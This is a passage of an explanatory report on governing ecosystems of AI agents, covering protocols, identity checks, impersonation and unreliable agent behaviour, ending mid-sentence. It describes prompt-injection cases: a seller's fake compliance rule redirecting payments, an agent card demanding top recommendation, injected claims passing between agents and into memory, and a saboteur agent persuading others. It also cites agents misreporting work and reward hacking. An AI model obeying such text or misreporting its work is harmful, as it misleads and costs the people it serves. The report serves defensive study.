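# Governing ecosystems of AI agents: impersonation, untrustworthy behaviour and supervision

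## From single agents to open agent ecosystems

An LLM-based agent is a large language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) combined with software that lets it carry out a task over many steps, such as finding a product, filling in a form or paying a bill. Businesses and private users have begun using these agents to deal with services that other people run, some of which are also agents. The governance of agent ecosystems covers the rules and checks that determine who may take part in these interactions, how each side can tell whom it is dealing with, and who is responsible for any damage.

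Agent ecosystems carry three recurring risks. The first is impersonation, in which an agent or the people behind it pose as someone else. The second is untrustworthy behaviour, in which they cheat or fail under their true name. The third is what researchers call impersonal service, in which an agent works exactly as its developer intended but gives every user the same thing, regardless of what each user wants. Despite the similar name, impersonal service is unrelated to impersonation.

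### The agent loop

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, defines an agent by a loop in which a model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. Software called the harness turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to the model; it may also pause for a person's approval. Further software, the scaffold, adds particular tools, a memory or access to a screen. A program that sends text through a fixed series of steps is not an agent in this sense, even if a language model performs every step, because it cannot change its approach in response to what happens. Reid and colleagues use "plan" for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying understanding or intent.

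The loop makes an agent hard to check in advance. The same request may take four steps one day and forty the next, and the developer cannot list every site and service the agent will reach.

Two agents form a multi-agent system once either can affect what the other does. They may interact through direct messages, calls from one program to another, or a shared folder that both read and write. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems, in which all the agents work under one set of controls, from open ones, in which agents from different developers find one another and cooperate without a common owner. A massive-agent ecosystem forms when many developers publish agent services (tasks that an agent performs for users or other agents) and users or their agents choose among them.

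### The parties to a purchase

Suppose the office manager of a dental clinic asks a shopping agent to buy a printer for less than $400. She is the user, the person who gives the instruction. The clinic is the principal, because the agent acts for the clinic and spends its money. The developer is the software company that wrote the agent, and the operator is a second company that runs it on its own servers. Often one firm is both developer and operator.

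The shopping agent cannot compare prices, so it uses a comparison service from an agent store, a catalogue where developers list their services. That service has its own developer and operator. The shopping agent then exchanges messages with a retailer's sales agent. For the clinic, the retailer and its agent are the counterparty. To pay, the shopping agent authorises a payment agent to spend up to $400 on this one order. Such a grant of limited authority is a delegation, and it is the second in the chain, because the clinic had already delegated the purchase to the shopping agent.

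Four agents and perhaps eight organisations have now taken part in buying one printer, and each sees only a small part of the transaction. The retailer has received a message that names the clinic, but it cannot directly check whether the clinic approved the order. The clinic cannot easily find out whether the comparison service ranked the printers honestly or whether the "retailer" is actually a retailer.

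Companies are already building systems roughly like this. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), Google Cloud and PayPal are developing a payment layer for shopping and merchant agents that communicate with each other from product search to delivery. The foundation hosts the protocol these agents use, so its account is partly promotional.

### What MCP and A2A settle, and what they leave open

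Agents from different makers need common formats, and two open protocols supply most of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, standardises how an application built on a language model connects to outside data and tools. A server offers tools with descriptions, and the application passes the descriptions to the model, which can then call a tool. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, standardises how one agent finds another and gives it work. Its central object is the agent card, a public file that lists an agent's name, skills, address and login method. A guide from the Agentic AI Foundation names three other objects: the task, which has an identifier and a current state; the message; and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) describes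 how these are used. The client agent fetches the card, puts its free text into a language model's input, decides on that basis whether to hand over the task, and later receives the result, without any person having to read the card.

Both protocols leave trust largely to the people who use them. The MCP specification tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and to obtain the user's consent before any tool runs, but it states that the protocol cannot enforce either rule. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, searched the two specifications for ways to govern a community of agents. They found no procedure for admitting or expelling members, none for referring decisions to human authority, and no tamper-evident log. Their criteria also include voting and the recording of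 dissent, which a shop hardly needs, so the very low scores they give both protocols overstate the problem for ordinary commerce. The legal gap matters more to the clinic. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out, A2A has no way to attach obligations to the legal person behind an agent. Organisations that work together through it must negotiate identity and liability separately, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes to the lack of a shared control system. The clinic's agent could use MCP and A2A to find the retailer's agent, place the order and follow its progress, but neither protocol would settle who pays if the wrong printer arrives.

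### Signatures, keys and credentials

Most proposals for closing the gap in identity depend on digital signatures. A signature uses a pair of keys, two long numbers that software generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a document, the owner's software first reduces it to a short digest, which changes if even one character of the document changes. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches both the key and the document, but nobody can feasibly forge a matching signature without the private key.

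A2A applies this method to agent cards, though signing them is optional. According to a technical guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the receiving software puts the card into a standard form so that differences in spacing do not matter, fetches the signer's published key and runs the test.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show who the signer is. A swindler can generate a pair of keys in a second and use them to put a valid signature on his own card.

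A signed credential supplies part of the answer. In it, an issuer vouches for a fact about somebody else until a set date, for instance that Northside Office Supplies runs the agent holding a certain public key, valid until 30 June. The clinic's agent checks the issuer's signature, then sends the sales agent a random number to sign, which requires the matching private key. If both checks pass, the clinic has good reason to believe it is dealing with Northside, provided that the issuer did its work properly and nobody has stolen the key.

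None of this makes the contents of a card true. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues stress that a genuine, correctly signed card may still exaggerate an agent's skills or carry text meant to sway the model that reads it. One card they found in public use stated that its own agent, called Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" whenever a user asks for a cryptocurrency agent. A valid signature on that card would have confirmed where it came from, but not whether the agent deserved the recommendation.

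### The ColorEcosystem blueprint

*ColorEcosystem* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the phone maker OPPO, is one of the broader proposals for organising a massive-agent ecosystem. It starts from three problems. The first is that agent services are impersonal. Two people can give the same instruction but want different things, and a food-ordering agent may order dishes that its user dislikes. The second is that the platforms that list services lack a common standard. MCP and A2A fix the format of individual functions, but no platform manages services from different developers in a uniform way, so users struggle to find what they need and businesses cannot set consistent prices. The third is that both developers and users can be untrustworthy. A malicious developer can publish a service that steals passwords, and a malicious user can use a legitimate service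 for spam or phishing.

The proposal has one component for each problem. An agent carrier holds the data that a user chooses to share and adapts services to that user. An agent store lists services from any developer who complies with its rules. An authoritative third party runs an agent audit, which examines developers before they publish a service and users before they invoke one. A failed audit blocks the action.

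Wu and colleagues have published code for part of the design. They did not test whether the carrier improves anyone's service or how many bad developers the audit would stop. They admit that a central auditor cannot be set up quickly. Until one exists, they suggest that a few manufacturers form an alliance to share the auditing, and that platforms keep relying on their existing supervision of behaviour, which acts only after a delay.

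The paper's list of problems is useful but incomplete. Impersonation is not one of its three headings. The paper attributes untrustworthy behaviour to malicious developers, careless developers and malicious users, but agents built by honest, competent people can also fail when they interact.

### Three tiers of governance

How much anyone can do about such failures depends on the rules the agents share. Reid and colleagues therefore classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

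| Tier | Rules in common | Basis of trust | Who can act on a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The organisation knows where each agent came from | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept an agreement or a platform's terms | The agreement or platform stands between the parties | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or the agreement for what passes between them |
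| Open environment | None, apart from standards that participants adopt voluntarily | Each side verifies the other or withholds trust | Each organisation for its own agents; beyond that, only collective action |

A company whose own agents sort and settle insurance claims is in the singular tier. Banks that pool signs of fraud under a joint agreement are in the federated tier, as are sellers whose pricing agents compete in one marketplace. An agent that deals with strangers across the public internet is in an open environment. Each tier adds new risks to those of the tier before it, and a company that moves from singular to federated governance can no longer correct everything itself.

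ColorEcosystem fits this scheme. Its central auditor would bind every developer and user to one set of rules, in effect turning an open environment into a federated one. This is feasible only if enough developers and users would accept a single authority. Wu and colleagues suggest ways to attract developers but give no evidence that developers would join.

### Why checks on each agent miss failures between agents

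Reid and colleagues give three reasons why testing each agent and admitting those that pass is not enough to supervise an ecosystem. Some failures arise only when agents interact, so no test of a single agent can reveal them. Some failures occur even though no agent is faulty. And small errors that would stay contained in one agent can spread and grow as other agents build on them.

They illustrate the point with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes on an accurate request but leaves out the departure airport and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with assumptions that are usually right but are suited to executives at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The remedy is a handover form with a field for each detail, which the booking agent refuses to process until every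 field is filled.

Even a form may not prevent misunderstandings between agents from different companies. The retailer's agent might use "delivery date" for the day the printer leaves the warehouse, while the clinic's agent interprets it as the day the printer arrives. Each agent would pass any test its own company set. Neither company could easily reconstruct the mistake afterwards, because each keeps its own logs and cannot inspect the other's agent.

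Adding a second agent to check the first helps less than one might expect. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, its agreement is weak evidence that the agent is right.

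Testing agents individually is still useful, although it cannot certify the combined system. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems, and the rest had other causes. In another, which examined a chain of one agent that planned, a second that executed and a third that criticised, a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected few of the errors they received. Better individual agents would therefore leave fewer errors to spread.

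### How far deployment has gone

In mid-2026 most organisations were not yet using agents in ways that would expose them to these failures between agents. Reid and colleagues consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found two dominant patterns. Companies used agents internally for work that a person or a program could check afterwards, above all writing code. They used narrow agents under strict limits for customer-facing work, such as extracting information from documents or answering queries from a handbook. "Multi-agent coordination by design is rare," they write. The main exception was programming, where a coding agent may start several worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-service systems sometimes passed a query from one agent to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time. The researchers had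 not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents from several business functions through explicit protocols.

Dealings between companies were at a similar stage. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents bargain over freight rates with trucking companies, which also mostly rely on people. These findings come from consultations with a selection of firms, so they show a pattern but not how many companies fit it.

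Later figures show agents spreading faster than connections between them. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of August 2026, in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. The survey question covers the use of agents, so a company with a hundred unconnected agents would still count.

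In the best available count of public A2A agents, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid agent cards, about one for every 116,000 domains. An earlier, smaller tally, API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026), lists 65 organisations with a card, only ten of which had published one that a standard-compliant program could read. Such searches miss agents on private networks and inside phones, where some of the larger uses may lie. The Agentic AI Foundation reports more than 150 supporting organisations and production use at Huawei, whose phone assistant passes tasks to agents inside apps. Even so, finding only 310 cards makes it unlikely that a large open market of agents already exists on the public web.

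Connections from agents to tools are far more common. The July release notes for the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main development kits, although automated installations inflate such figures. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registries that list over 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers. Many are short-lived or poorly protected. In that study, 41.6% of confirmed servers had vanished by the next measurement about three days later, and 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting access. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that 76 of 179 listed servers accepted a connection, so a listing is poor evidence that a server works.

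The tools have also become more consequential. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Stein's study of about 177,000 public MCP tools, covers November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, the share of tools that change something in the outside world, rather than only read from it, rose from 27% to 65%, according to the summary in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026). Software development accounted for 67% of all the tools, and companies also told Reid and colleagues that agents do most of their work in this field.

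Private users may bring companies into open agent ecosystems sooner than the companies plan. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source system that pursues broad requests with little supervision, have started to act as customers of services that companies designed for people. Once a customer sends an agent instead of typing, the company no longer governs every agent in its system, though it may believe it does. It may also have no agreement with whoever runs that agent.

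## Impersonation of agents, companies and people

A company wants to know whether a visitor signing in to its website is the customer, an agent working for the customer, or a thief with the customer's password. Many websites judge this from information the visitor supplies. Agents have a similar problem with one another, because what an agent knows about a counterparty often comes from text the counterparty wrote. In both cases, an impersonator can supply false information.

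It takes five main forms, which differ in who is deceived and which signal misleads them.

| Form | Who makes the mistake | Signal | Why the signal is no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile program poses as a well-known agent | A website | The name that the program sends with each request | Any program can send any name |
| An agent poses as a human visitor | A website | A browser label | Agents can operate ordinary browsers |
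| A false service poses as a known or approved company | An agent looking for a supplier | A description in a store or registry | The service's own operator wrote it |
| Someone poses as an agent's owner | The agent | A display name | On many chat services, users choose their own |
| A false agent asks for access | An employee or administrator | A genuine approval screen | The screen shows who runs the login system, not who made the agent |

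### Hostile programs that use an agent's name

Every request to a website normally includes a user-agent string, a short line of text that names the browser or program that sent it. The sender controls this text and the website cannot verify it from the string alone, but site owners still rely on it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon each run separately named bots to collect training data, to index pages for search and to fetch a page when a user asks a question. Site owners can admit or block each bot by name, as Pogorelec explains in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026), but this works only if bots identify themselves accurately.

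*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits during one week in October 2026 under the name of a widely used consumer agent, which the article does not identify. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits were credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk. The attackers presumably used the agent's name because a marketplace that wants to serve its customers' agents will hesitate to block all traffic under that name.

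The figures come from Cequence, a security company that counted visits to websites in five industries and sorted them by what each visitor did. Cequence sells bot management and protection against account takeover, so it gains customers when companies worry about false agents. The false agent made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted that week. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because software that tries stolen passwords can produce enormous numbers of visits, and a single attacker could account for all 414,210. Data from one marketplace also cannot show how common the disguise is. The evidence that these visits were hostile is much stronger, because the false agent went only to the sign-in page and failed every time, which a real shopper's agent would be unlikely to do.

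Attackers can also change names with almost no effort. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one actor who posed as 32 different AI bots while searching for login details. If a site blocks a name, it turns away the real agent's users, while the attacker can pick another name.

How much a false name matters depends on what the agent does on the site. A shop can tolerate being wrong about who is reading its product reviews, but not about who is changing the delivery address on an account. In a separate sample of 281,627 agent visits from mid-October, Cequence found that 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account.

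### Agents that look like human visitors

Cequence also found the reverse case at a large telecom carrier, where an agent appeared throughout as an ordinary desktop browser. In September 2026, the day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the carrier's websites. It grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The agent signed in, passed multi-factor authentication (which requires a second proof, such as a code, as well as a password), looked at bills, checked whether old phones qualified for trade-in and put new ones in the basket.

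A browser update exposed this traffic. The carrier's human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98% on it in about 48 hours. That pattern fits one operator updating a fleet of browsers on its own servers, not thousands of separate households updating their own. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the carrier let the traffic continue under monitoring.

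Multi-factor authentication is meant to stop people who lack the customer's permission. The agent apparently had permission in this case, so the authentication did not fail in the usual sense. But a successful login shows only that the visitor had the right password and code. It does not show whether the customer or a piece of software entered them, or how much authority the customer had given the software.

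Most agents appear to give no proof of identity. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures that Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, collected from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites between July and September 2026. Among the agent sessions that Arkose classed as legitimate, 97.7% included no verified disclosure of identity. That figure would presumably include agents that truthfully gave their name without proof, as well as agents that gave no name, so it does not measure how many agents lied.

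Meta's personal agent, Muse, shows how little deliberate deception this form of impersonation requires. Muse uses a browser inside its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in a data centre. Websites identify the browser as Chrome, which may well be accurate, but it is a mistake to assume that a person is using it. Arkose calls Muse a "non-disclosing good agent", a category separate from malicious agents and from good agents that identify themselves.

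Some websites look at where a request comes from instead of the name it carries. DataDome, another company that sells protection against bots, examined a sample of Muse's traffic and found that 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A site that trusts home internet connections more than data centres would therefore flag Muse's traffic as unusual, but it still could not tell a customer's agent from an attacker's program, because attackers can rent space in data centres too.

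Suspicious techniques are also a poor guide to whether an agent is malicious. Arkose rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because Instinct used methods that fraudsters also favour, yet it linked no session of either Instinct or Muse to an attack. The criminals at Cequence's marketplace, meanwhile, used the name of a respectable agent. Arkose's finding of no attacks depends on its own judgement of what counts as an attack, and does not account for undetected fraud.

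A company such as a bank shuts out customers who use agents if it blocks every automated visitor, but admitting them all also lets in fraud on a large scale. Arkose identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to open fake accounts.

The number of visits by agents is growing quickly. DataDome counted 29.1 million requests from Muse in its first 12 days of full availability, and in its sample 8.9% reached sensitive pages such as logins, payments and forms. Most of these went to forms, which received about eight times as many requests as login pages. A company that receives a completed enquiry form may well assume that a person wrote it. Reid and colleagues treat the weakening of this assumption as a risk in its own right, since some systems rely on the other party being human.

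The evidence from the three companies may overlap. The agent at the telecom carrier was a personal agent that a major consumer platform launched in September, and Muse fits that description. If it was Muse, much of the recent evidence on agents that resemble human visitors concerns a single product, and Meta could considerably reduce the problem by identifying it.

### False services and false payees

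An agent looking for a supplier can make the same mistake that a website can. It reads descriptions in a store or registry, chooses one, and may then pay the recipient named in the description. The cryptocurrency agent that recommended itself above all others in its card advertised under its own name, but a false service poses as an established company or as part of the marketplace's official infrastructure.

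*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026) examines three systems through which agents find services and pay for them. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents and pays through the Solana blockchain. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a framework whose agents register in a central directory. Version 0.2.0 of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents to record what the user wanted, what was in the basket and what payment the user approved. Louck found 33 flaws: 11 in CoralOS, 8 in uAgents and 14 in AP2.

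In one case, an agent booking a business trip searches a marketplace for a payment processor. It finds a listing where the seller has added a note, written like a compliance rule, that directs all payments to the attacker's account. Several models followed the note and sent the money there. Nothing crashed, the signatures were valid and the records looked normal, because the agent had authorised the payment. It had mistaken the seller's text for the marketplace's policy.

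Louck distinguishes whether the false text reaches the agent from whether the model obeys it. The text always reached the agent, because the marketplace passed listings on without checking their integrity. To measure whether models obeyed it, he ran 1,440 trials on eight models from five providers. He tested each model with three versions of the text and three settings for how random its output was, running 20 trials of each combination.

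| Model | Share of trials in which the attack changed the agent's behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash, Mistral | 99–100% |
| GPT-4o | 68% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Gemini Pro | 0% |

Louck attributes the zeros to alignment training, which shapes what instructions a model will follow. Price or size alone would not explain them, since Claude 3 Haiku is small. Several of these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how agents built on current models would behave. A model that refused three versions of a deceptive text might accept a fourth.

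Louck calls a flaw structural when the fault lies in the platform's software, and better models would not help with these flaws. In three of the 33 cases, a platform took a payment's destination from an untrusted source without checking that the account belonged to the party due to receive the money. However carefully a model chose a supplier, the software could still pay somebody else. Louck redirected a payment in this way on a running CoralOS system. He also combined three flaws in a single run that stole an agent's login secret, altered its behaviour and diverted its payment.

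Only some of the 33 flaws involve impersonation. Three involve listings that a platform accepts unchecked, three involve payment destinations, and four expose login secrets that would let a thief act as somebody else's agent. Most of the others concern what a party may do once it has logged in, or what happens when two payment requests arrive at once. The strength of the evidence also varies. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on running software, but established nearly all of those in uAgents and AP2 by analysing the code. A company that builds a product on AP2 may have added checks that the reference code lacks.

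Louck tested the three platforms as shipped, and none included a list of approved payment destinations. With this simple defence, the dental clinic could limit its shopping agent to paying accounts that its bookkeeper had already confirmed by phone, so no listing could redirect the $400 to an unconfirmed account. However, the agent could not buy from a new supplier until someone had checked it, which removes part of the reason for searching an open marketplace.

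Louck also built a more general defence, a program that sits between the agent and the commerce service. Among other things, it checks that nobody has altered a response and ties each caller to an identity. For flaws that pass through ordinary web traffic, it stopped every attack in four of the five structural classes and blocked no harmless requests. For exposed login secrets, it could only issue warnings. These results are encouraging, but Louck designed both the defence and the tests. The program also does not address persuasive text that a genuine seller wrote and sent unaltered.

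### People who pose as an agent's owner

An agent has to determine whose instructions to follow. Suppose the clinic's shopping agent receives its instructions through a staff chat service. A stranger gets into the chat, changes his display name to the office manager's, and asks the agent to send the printer to a new address. If the harness passes the model only the name and the message, the model cannot tell the two people apart. It may treat an odd request as suspicious, but probably not a plausible change of address.

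The remedy is for the harness to identify the sender by account identifier instead of display name before the message reaches the model. Chat services generally give each account a fixed identifier that its user cannot edit. Checking it would stop the stranger with a copied name, but not someone who had taken over the manager's account. It also would not show whether the manager has authority to spend the clinic's money.

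A secret identifies an agent more reliably than a display name, but only until it leaks. CoralOS gives each agent a secret as its password. Louck found that, in the default configuration, the software wrote these secrets into the server's logs. He recovered one within 138 milliseconds of the start of a session and used it to gain full access as that agent. Operations staff, outside monitoring companies and cloud providers may be able to read such logs, but none of them should be able to act for the clinic.

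### BluePhishing and the genuine approval screen

People can also mistakenly grant access to an unfamiliar agent that asks for it. In November 2026 the security company Proofpoint published an attack of this kind on Microsoft Entra Agent ID, the system that manages the identities of AI agents in Microsoft's cloud. Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) traces the weakness to the system's design, which closely follows Microsoft's older model for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways. One of these is consent phishing, in which an attacker persuades someone to grant permissions to a harmful application instead of stealing a password.

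The new version exploits the agent blueprint, a template that an organisation can use to create many agents with the same settings. Compass Security's *entra agent id from a security perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the login credentials, while each agent's identity holds the permissions. Whoever controls a blueprint's credentials may therefore be able to use every agent made from it.

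In BluePhishing, the attacker owns the blueprint and keeps it in their own cloud account. The victim receives a link to a real Microsoft approval screen. According to *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the research, a single approval could let the attacker create up to 250 agent identities inside the victim's organisation. An administrator's approval can cover the whole organisation, whereas an ordinary employee can grant only the access they already have. In its experiment, Proofpoint used the method to read information about an organisation's users and groups.

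The login page here is genuine and the question on it comes from Microsoft, so the usual advice against phishing, to check for a genuine page, does not help. The victim needs to know who made the agent and what that person intends to do with the access, and a genuine page is no evidence of either.

The approval was also hard to inspect or undo. Entra automatically gave the foreign blueprint the right to create agents. Proofpoint found that an administrator could not withdraw that right separately, although the organisation could control the original consent. During the tests, Microsoft's management tools did not show some of the permissions that the new agents inherited from the blueprint, so an administrator checking those tools could have underestimated what the agents were able to do.

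BluePhishing is so far a demonstration. Proofpoint had no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack, and it warned Microsoft before publishing the details. The company sells security products for AI agents, so it benefits from attention to the subject, but Microsoft and other researchers can check its claim about how a particular system behaves. Proofpoint advises organisations to restrict who may approve outside blueprints, examine the permissions requested and watch the logs for newly created agents. Restricting approval may soon matter more, because Microsoft had scheduled a change for November 2026 that would let ordinary users create blueprints by default. Antipov notes that this gives attackers more options.

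### Why running many agents is not impersonation

The 250 identities are alarming because an outsider could create them without the organisation's informed consent. That number is not unusual. Blueprints exist so that a company can create many similar agents, and the agent at the telecom carrier ran on a fleet of browsers that served many customers. An operator can run a thousand agents without deceiving anyone if the other side can tell that they all belong to the same operator, or has no reason to care.

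Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post and comment there, and people can read along. In February the security firm Wiz disclosed that anyone could edit posts without logging in. It also found that about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents.

The open editing let a stranger impersonate an agent by changing what appeared under its name, so readers could not know whether a post came from the agent, its owner or someone else. People who took a remarkable post as evidence of how agents behave when left to themselves were relying on the display name to identify its author.

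There are about 88 agents per owner on average, though a few people may own enormous numbers and many only one. Owning many agents does not in itself involve a false identity. An owner might run one agent to summarise news, another to write code and dozens more as an experiment, all under their own name. The total would mislead only readers who took the 1.5 million agents to be 1.5 million independent participants.

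Deception begins when an owner encourages that reading for gain. If one person's 88 agents each praise the same printer shop as though they were separate customers, this is a Sybil attack, in which one actor appears to be many. The clinic's agent would need to know who owns each agent to detect the attack, even if all 88 cards had valid signatures.

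## Untrustworthy behaviour in dealings between agents

Even if the clinic's shopping agent has checked every signature and is dealing with the real comparison service and the real Northside Office Supplies, the clinic can still end up with a bad printer at a high price. A counterparty with a proven identity may cheat, follow instructions that a stranger inserted into text it reads, or make mistakes, and other agents may then build on its output.

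### Four causes of one bad purchase

The comparison service ranks a $390 printer first, although another shop sells the same model for $310. At least four events could have produced that ranking.

| Cause | What happened at the comparison service | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious developer or user | The developer secretly sells the top place | Removing the developer or making it pay for the loss |
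| Honest agent taken over by text | A shop's product page contained an instruction to rank that shop first, and the agent followed it | Preventing outside text from acting as an instruction |
| Deception that the task rewards | The operator scores the agent on finished comparisons, and the agent reports checking twenty shops after checking two | Changing what the operator rewards and inspecting the work itself |
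| Plain error | The agent mistook the $310 printer for an older model | A more accurate agent or a check on its figures |

The clinic sees the same list in all four cases, so it cannot tell which remedy to ask for. Removing the developer makes sense if the developer sold the top place, but it would achieve little if the product page took over the service, because the page could do the same to the next honest service that read it.

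Nobody has good figures on how common each cause is in commerce, but people's public complaints about their own agents give a rough indication. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories and rated 3.4% as severe. About 43% involved overeagerness, 17% destructive actions and 6% reward hacking, which means cheating to satisfy a test or score without doing the job. Nobody verified the events, and people can't report deception they never noticed, so cheating may be more common than its 6% share suggests.

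### How an instruction passes from agent to agent

Prompt injection is text that a model mistakes for an instruction, like the false compliance rule in Louck's marketplace tests. Agents that read each other's work are especially exposed to it because, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out, one agent's output becomes another's input.

In the clinic's purchase, the injected text might instruct any agent that reads a shop's page to describe the shop as the only approved supplier for medical offices. The comparison service reads the page and includes the claim in its results. The shopping agent might have distrusted the page, but it sees only a summary from a service it selected, and it tells the payment agent that the supplier is approved. The payment agent has no other source for this claim. The claim appears to come from a more reputable source after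 each handover, although nobody has checked it.

The false claim can also affect later purchases. If the shopping agent stores "approved supplier" in its long-term memory, it will rely on that claim when it orders paper next month, even if the shop has since removed the claim from its page. Wibowo and Polyzos call this memory poisoning. Yu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents*, also describe experiments with a self-copying attack, in which an image that took over one agent spread exponentially to others.

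Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula counted injection attempts outside the laboratory, on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026) reports 506 injection attacks in the 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments they collected from the network's first 72 hours, or about one for every 45 items. A single actor was responsible for 61% of the attempts to make other agents call outside software and for 86% of the manipulative content.

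People had instructed the most prolific manipulators among the agents to behave that way, Riegler explains in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*. In a later and larger collection, *When Agents Talk* (2026) found over 3,000 posts with scams, injections, phishing or possibly harmful code among 228,684. Two accounts had posted all of the largest group, a scam that offered automated trading signals. Blocking a handful of accounts would therefore have removed much of the problem, though their owners could have opened new ones.

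Both counts measure attempts, not how many agents obeyed. The Decoder's *Moltbook, the thriving social network for AI agents* reports a field test in which the security company Zenity Labs published posts with links to a harmless site of its own. More than 1,000 separate agent endpoints visited the site within a week. Posts that told a story worked, but crude injected commands did not. The test shows that strangers could reach and steer many agents. It does not show how far they could have pushed them, because following a link is a much smaller step than handing over a password.

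### How a false claim wins an argument

One defence is to have several agents debate the answer. *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when one of them is a saboteur. Three copies of the same model answered a question separately, read one another's answers, and could then revise their own. After three rounds, the majority answer counted as the group's. The researchers gave one copy a wrong answer, told it to persuade the other two, and reminded it each round to hold its position. They used 100 questions from each of four collections, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law, and repeated each test five times.

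With the saboteur present, the group's final accuracy was 10 to almost 40 percentage points lower than in a debate among honest copies. Some of this loss required no persuasion, because the saboteur held one of three votes and both of the others had to be right to outvote it. The change in accuracy between the first and last rounds is a better measure of persuasion, because the saboteur had its vote from the start.

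| Model | Change in group accuracy between first and last round, across the four collections |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20 to 30 points lower |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 to 25 points lower |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9 to 23 points lower |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 9 to 17 points lower |
| GPT-4o | 6 points lower to 9 points higher |

GPT-4o, the strongest of the five models, largely resisted the saboteur. Its honest copies moved away from the saboteur's answer on all four collections. But when the saboteur drafted several arguments and used the one that another model ranked as most convincing, GPT-4o's result on common misconceptions changed from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of 5. All five models are now old, and three were small even in 2024, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

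Agents can also mislead each other without a saboteur. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*, describe a cycle in which one agent invents a fact, others accept it, and repeated exchanges make it look better supported. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debating models frequently abandoned a correct answer after reading a peer's faulty reasoning, and that debate could lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% on hard knowledge questions after debating, and 66.7% when each reviewed its own work alone.

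The evidence is mixed. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that debate consistently raised group accuracy on logic problems, and that initially accurate teams got the best results. Debate may help with these problems because an agent can check each step of a logical argument, whereas it often has to decide whether to trust a factual claim without being able to check it.

Even where debate helps, it makes the agents' agreement less informative. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measured this by calculating how many independent voters a group of three agents is worth:

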